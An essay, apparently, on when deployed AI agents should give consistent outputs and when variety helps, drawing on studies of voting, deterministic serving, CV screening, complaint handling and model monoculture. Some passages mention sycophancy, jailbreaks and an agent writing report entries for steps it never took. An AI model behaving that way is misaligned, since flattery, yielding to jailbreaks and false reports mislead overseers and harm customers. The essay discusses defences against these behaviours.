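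The Act can also be read more strictly, because Recital 74, part of its introductory text, and its testing rules both tie consistent performance to a system's intended purpose. If a credit system's purpose includes treating identical applicants alike, a regulator could object if the system accepts an application in one run and rejects the same application in the next. Under Article 15, the European Commission must also encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which could include running the same case several times.

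## When to make a deployed agent consistent and when to keep its variety

Fairness is one reason to make an agent consistent. A regulator might object to a credit system that accepts an application in one run and rejects it in the next. Likewise, the shop with the refund agent should give the same answer to two customers whose jackets arrived equally late. Consistency also makes failures easier to fix, because an engineer can reproduce them, and it lets an auditor rerun last month's requests and expect the same decisions.

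An agent whose runs differ may solve a problem on its third attempt that it failed on its first, and it can give a wider range of ideas to someone who wants them. A reviewer can also detect some errors by noticing where the runs disagree. An organization that deploys an agent therefore has to decide where it wants consistency, and the methods for achieving it differ considerably in their drawbacks and in the problems they fix.

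### What a majority vote can repair

Voting is attractive because it promises to make an agent steadier and more accurate at once. Suppose the refund agent is right 60% of the time on every request, and the shop runs it five times and takes the majority answer. If the runs are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2+\binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4+0.6^5 = 0.346+0.259+0.078 = 0.683$$

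Agent B's errors are pure chance, so a vote of five runs raises its accuracy from 60% to 68%, and a vote of 25 would raise it to 85%. The other two imaginary agents also average 60%, but a vote of five helps them much less.

| Agent | One run is right | Vote of five is right | Two runs disagree | Two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fixed failures) | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B (60% on every task) | 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
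| C (90% on half, 30% on half) | 60% | 58% | 30% | 14% |

Voting makes C far more consistent and slightly less accurate. It strengthens whatever the agent usually does, which helps on C's strong half, where the majority is right 99% of the time instead of 90%. On the weak half, a single run is right 30% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 16% of the time, so the vote discards about half of the agent's occasional successes. With 25 runs, C's accuracy would fall to 51%. (These figures assume two possible answers, as at the refund desk. If wrong answers are scattered over many options, the right one can win with less than half of the votes.)

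Voting had mixed results in Mehta's question-answering study, even with ten runs: Llama gained 4.4 points and Gemini lost 0.4. Llama had the most to gain because only 25% of its errors came on questions where it kept to one or two routes, compared with 61% of Claude's.

The shop could instead collect votes from different companies' models, but these share many errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A panel of the most accurate models may therefore be less independent than a panel of less accurate ones.

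### Temperature, seeds and servers

Lowering the temperature is free where the provider still allows it, but the effect depends on the model. In Mehta's small test, lowering it from 0.7 to zero reduced Llama's average from 3.3 different routes per question to 2.3 and left its accuracy at 82%. Llama was still far from consistent. GPT-4o, an older model, gained nine points of accuracy. Gemini took the same actions in more than 99% of runs even at 0.7, until Mehta also changed the top-p setting. A team should measure how much its agent varies rather than infer it from the temperature.

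A fixed random seed helps with audits more than with fairness. Suppose 100 customers fill in a shop's web form, which turns the same facts into exactly the same text, and the shop's agent is right on that request 60% of the time. If the agent uses a new seed for each customer, about 60 get the right decision. With one fixed seed, all 100 get the same decision, and there is a 40% chance that it is wrong. The shop can draw a new seed for each request and store it, so that an auditor can replay any decision without every customer's result depending on the same seed.

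Exact replay also requires deterministic serving. Qin and colleagues point out that batch-invariant kernels are not enough, because the scheduler and the cache must also feed them the same input. Deterministic serving can also slow the server down. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server whose total throughput fell by 56% when one request that needed deterministic output joined ten ordinary ones, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Newer methods cause much less slowdown. *CoRun* reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving, and *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic kernels add about 1.8% to response time. These are developers' figures for their own systems on different hardware, so they don't show which method is best.

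### Fixed procedures and different wording

Many companies lay out an agent's tasks in advance, which makes its work easier to follow, but the results can still vary. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had AI models screen 572 CVs against a fixed rubric of seven criteria, such as required skills and seniority. The language models chose a level for each criterion, and a formula turned the levels into a score. Each model scored every CV seven times.

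The researchers averaged the seven scores to get a reference shortlist of five candidates per job. In a typical run, GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlist omitted 18% of those candidates and GPT-6 Luna's omitted 30%. Their verdicts on whether a candidate fit the job differed from the usual verdict for that candidate in only 1.7% of cases for Sol and 5.6% for Luna. Small changes in score were enough to move candidates on or off the shortlist, partly because the coarse scoring produced many ties at the cut-off.

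Ul Haq and colleagues also tested Laya, a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Laya was fully deterministic, giving every CV the same score in all seven runs. But when the researchers added a name to a shortlisted candidate's CV, Laya dropped that candidate in 16% to 24% of cases, depending on the group the name suggested. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure never exceeded 15%. A company that chose Laya for its repeatability would have got shortlists that depended more on whether a CV included a name than GPT-6.1 Sol's did.

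Wording has a similar effect on decisions much like the refund agent's. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used AI to rewrite Americans' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different ages, places, education levels and social backgrounds. Three AI systems, including GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of zero, then decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites changed the facts despite instructions not to, but decisions still varied among the rewrites in which neither of two AI auditors found a change that mattered.

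One remedy is to rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before the agent decides. When Priest tried this with GPT-4o-mini, the gap between education levels shrank by 94% and the gap between social backgrounds by 87%, though both had been under half a percentage point to begin with. Individual decisions became no more stable. Averaging the decisions over three standard styles reduced disagreement about money by less than one percentage point. So a method that makes an agent fairer between groups may still leave it just as likely to treat two customers with the same complaint differently.

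### Training an agent to be consistent

A developer can also train the model itself to ignore irrelevant differences. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this in a Google DeepMind paper, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion, and a jailbreak is text that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

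The researchers first recorded the model's response to a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. They then added a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user likes answer A, and trained the model to give its original response. A second method trained the model's internal activity on the altered prompt to match its activity on the clean one. Both methods reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by similar amounts, but the first was more effective against jailbreaks.

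This training targets differences caused by changes in the prompt, not differences between repeated runs of the same prompt. A model that has learned to ignore the user's opinion still samples its tokens, so it may answer the same question differently on another run, even when the prompt contains no opinion. The method would suit a refund agent that treats "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently, provided the developer knew which response to train it to give to both.

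That choice matters because the model learns from its own answers, including the wrong ones. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites research by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse. If the agent wrongly refuses late-delivery claims in their plainest form, training it to be consistent would teach it to refuse them in every form.

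Mehta's study of coding agents on SWE-bench reached the same conclusion about agents that misread a task: "consistency only amplifies whatever interpretation the model commits to." He tried to correct the misreadings with instructions. Telling the models to state their understanding of the bug before editing left Claude's success rate at 65% and raised GPT-5's only from 44% to 46%. Telling GPT-5 to write a failing test first made no difference overall, because gains on some projects canceled out losses on others.

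### Abstaining when runs disagree

An agent that can't be made right might at least hold back when it is likely to be wrong. Agents do this poorly on their own. Mehta gave coding agents reports of bugs that he had already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models still edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs.

An operator can have an agent abstain when its runs disagree. In his question-answering study, Mehta ran each agent three times and accepted an answer only when all three runs agreed. The last column below, calculated from his figures, shows the share of a single run's errors that this rule would prevent if someone correctly answered every question on which the agent abstained.

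| Model | Accuracy of one run | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 38% |

For three of the four models, the rule is clearly better than checking at random. With Claude, a person would handle 38% of the questions and stop 59% of the errors. With Gemini, they would handle 35% and stop 38%, which is hardly better than chance.

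Agreement also predicted errors better than the agents' stated confidence did. Given one question the agent got wrong and one it got right, ranking them by agreement marked the wrong one as more doubtful 65% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Ranking them by stated confidence did so 48% to 55% of the time, about the same as a coin flip.

Abstention triples the number of runs, which cost between 3 and 15 cents per question in this study. The larger burden is on people, who would have to handle about 40% of the questions, and more under a stricter rule. When Mehta required five GPT-5 runs to agree, accuracy rose to 90.2%, but the agent answered only 48% of the questions. An error rate of nearly 10% is still too high for the refund desk, where checking pays for itself once errors reach 5%. Mehta also warns that the agent may abstain more often on rare kinds of question or on requests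 in minority languages, so some groups of the shop's customers could wait longer for a decision.

He calculated all of this from recorded runs. A reviewer who knows that every proposal they receive is disputed might read more carefully, or stop looking at the unanimous ones.

### When every copy makes the same choice

Consistency can be good for one organization but have bad effects when thousands of organizations use similar models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared these on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, the 50 responses from one model had an average similarity above 0.8, even at a temperature of 1. The average similarity between responses from two different models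 ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models returned the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that such scores exaggerate the problem, since any two answers to one request share a topic and a format. Using responses from the original study, they looked at pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. A larger problem is that nobody has measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried, but suspected that most of their participants had used AI. Still, when the team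 asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses included a river.

Uniform decisions about people can do a lot of harm. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm ranks the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked them independently at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, would get no interview. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the language models in the study at random, about 20% got none, so using different models helped a lot but still left many applicants without an interview.

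Some of that exclusion is justified, because every firm should reject an applicant who can't do the job. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found good and bad reasons for agreement in the same models. They had ten open models choose between two applicants for a vacancy, before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models better at picking applicants whose skills fit the job, and it raised the share of applicants whom all ten rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. But it made eight of the ten less favorable to older applicants, and the share whom every model rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

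Creel and Hellman (2022) make the moral case against uniformity. They argue that one employer who rejects a good applicant for an arbitrary reason usually does the applicant no wrong, because employers don't owe it to applicants to choose efficiently. But they think a person is wronged when so many employers or lenders apply the same arbitrary criteria that the person loses access to an important part of life, because exclusion on that scale needs a justification that arbitrary criteria can't provide. They suggest keeping several models of about equal accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision, so that the errors don't always fall on the same people.

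Many copies of an agent can also fail together in a more ordinary way. If a thousand shops use a refund agent that misreads a clause about late deliveries, they will all refuse the same kind of valid claim on the same day. Such failures are easier to undo than scattered errors, which have to be found one by one. Once one shop finds the error, the others can search for every late-delivery claim and pay it. But the losses may be large before anyone notices.

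### When chance decides between like cases

Leaving decisions to chance treats like cases differently. If GPT-6 Luna shortlists a candidate in one run and drops them in the next, the candidate has done nothing to deserve either result. Another employer's run could go the other way, but that doesn't help a candidate who applied for only one job.

An open lottery is easier to defend than the sampling inside a language model. A lottery's organizer can limit it to applicants who are about equally good, give each the same chance, and record the draw. An agent's sampling gives people odds that nobody chose or can see. The random choice between models that Creel and Hellman propose is closer to a lottery, because someone has decided in advance which models are good enough to include.

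Their argument also supports consistency at the refund desk. They accept that an organization may wrong people by announcing how it will decide and then deciding differently. The shop has published a refund policy, and its customers bought their jackets on those terms. One shop's refusal also doesn't shut anyone out of an important part of life, so there is little reason to vary decisions just to spread the errors across different customers.

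Inconsistency also gives customers who keep asking an advantage over those who accept the first refusal. If the agent approves a request 60% of the time and customers can ask again, three attempts give a 94% chance of at least one approval, whatever the policy calls for.

How much chance differences in model output affect people depends on how reviewers use that output. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score next to each application, produced by one of two equally accurate models chosen at random. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Yet showing officers the more favorable of an applicant's two scores didn't meaningfully raise the chance of admission.

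The officers read essays and recommendation letters, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. They may also have given the scores too little weight for them to help or hurt. The experiment varied the model instead of rerunning the same one, but an officer who sees only one score can't tell whether a different model or another run would have changed it. Reviewers who form their own view of each case can evidently keep a lot of arbitrary variation from affecting their decisions, but a refund reviewer who approves most proposals without reading them will pass that variation on to customers.

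### Designs for three kinds of work

How much variety an agent should keep depends on who can recognize a good result and how soon they can do it. The table compares possible designs for a refund agent, a coding agent and a brainstorming tool.

| Tool | Let vary | Keep fixed | How a result gets chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | How the agent investigates | Possible actions, amounts, report | By the policy, with disputes going to the reviewer |
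| Coding agent | Attempts at a fix | Permissions, tests, report | By the tests, then by the reviewer |
| Brainstorming tool | The ideas | Little besides the format | By the user's taste |

The refund agent could investigate each request in three separate runs and look things up in any order. Ordinary software would then allow it only to grant the refund, refuse it, or refer the request to the reviewer. The software would calculate the amount from the order record, so a £60 refund couldn't become £600. It would also produce a report with the same fields in the same places every time, including the delivery date, the policy clause, each run's decision, and whether each run opened the order record. The reviewer could then learn what a suspicious report looks like, however much the agent's investigation varied.

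The software should fill in those fields from the log, because a language model that writes its own report can produce a plausible entry for a step it never took. A reviewer who has seen 500 tidy reports may not question the next one. A report with a false entry would be like the green "OK" light in the cockpit experiments, which stayed on even when the automation had missed a fault. All three runs can also be wrong together, so the reviewer would need to check a random sample of the unanimous requests along with the disputed ones.

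Researchers have tested some parts of this design with people. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to use a signal whose meaning stayed the same, and several experiments have shown that agreement between AI answers can mislead. Some companies already send uncertain cases to experts and check a sample of the rest, though the survey describing this didn't measure how many errors the experts catch. Combining a varying search with fixed actions and a fixed report is only a proposal here. A company could test it fairly cheaply by giving half of its reviewers the fixed reports and half the agent's own explanations, then comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

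For the coding agent, variety is worth paying for when good tests exist. In Mehta's SWE-bench study, the share of bugs with at least one successful fix rose from 65% with one attempt to 74% with three for Claude, and from 44% to 58% for GPT-5. Each attempt cost $3.26 with Claude and 62 cents with GPT-5, so the two extra attempts cost roughly $70 per additional bug fixed with Claude and $9 with GPT-5. These gains assume that the right fix can be identified by running tests. The study used the project's own tests for this, but a programmer who reports a new bug often has no test for it yet.

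More attempts don't help with the eight bugs that no model ever fixed, where the obvious reading of the bug report is wrong. The programmer could ask the agent to state its reading, then approve that reading before any coding starts. Mehta told agents to state their understanding, which had no effect by itself, but nobody read what they wrote. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, but that doesn't show they would notice a misreading. Yan and colleagues' tool for comparing runs could help the programmer after the coding is done, though it hasn't yet had a controlled test.

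Users of the brainstorming tool can judge each idea at a glance and lose little by ignoring a bad one, so there is hardly any reason to want the same list twice. Rerunning the model may be a poor way to get variety, though. Of the 37 comparisons that Schaeffer and colleagues found in 750 metaphors about time, 26 appeared only in the 132 responses that offered several metaphors at once. Asking for ten ideas in one response will probably produce more variety than asking for one idea ten times.

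Rewording the request also helps somewhat. When the model was told to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. Variety rose from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't ask people whether the reworded prompts gave better ideas. Neither they nor Jiang and colleagues tested a brainstorming tool with users.

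The right amount of variety can change within a single job. Suppose the shop's marketing manager asks for 20 slogans, picks one, and tells the same tool to email it to 5,000 customers. Differences between runs are welcome while the tool is writing slogans, but when it sends the email, the manager needs it to send exactly the slogan they approved, once, to the people on the list.
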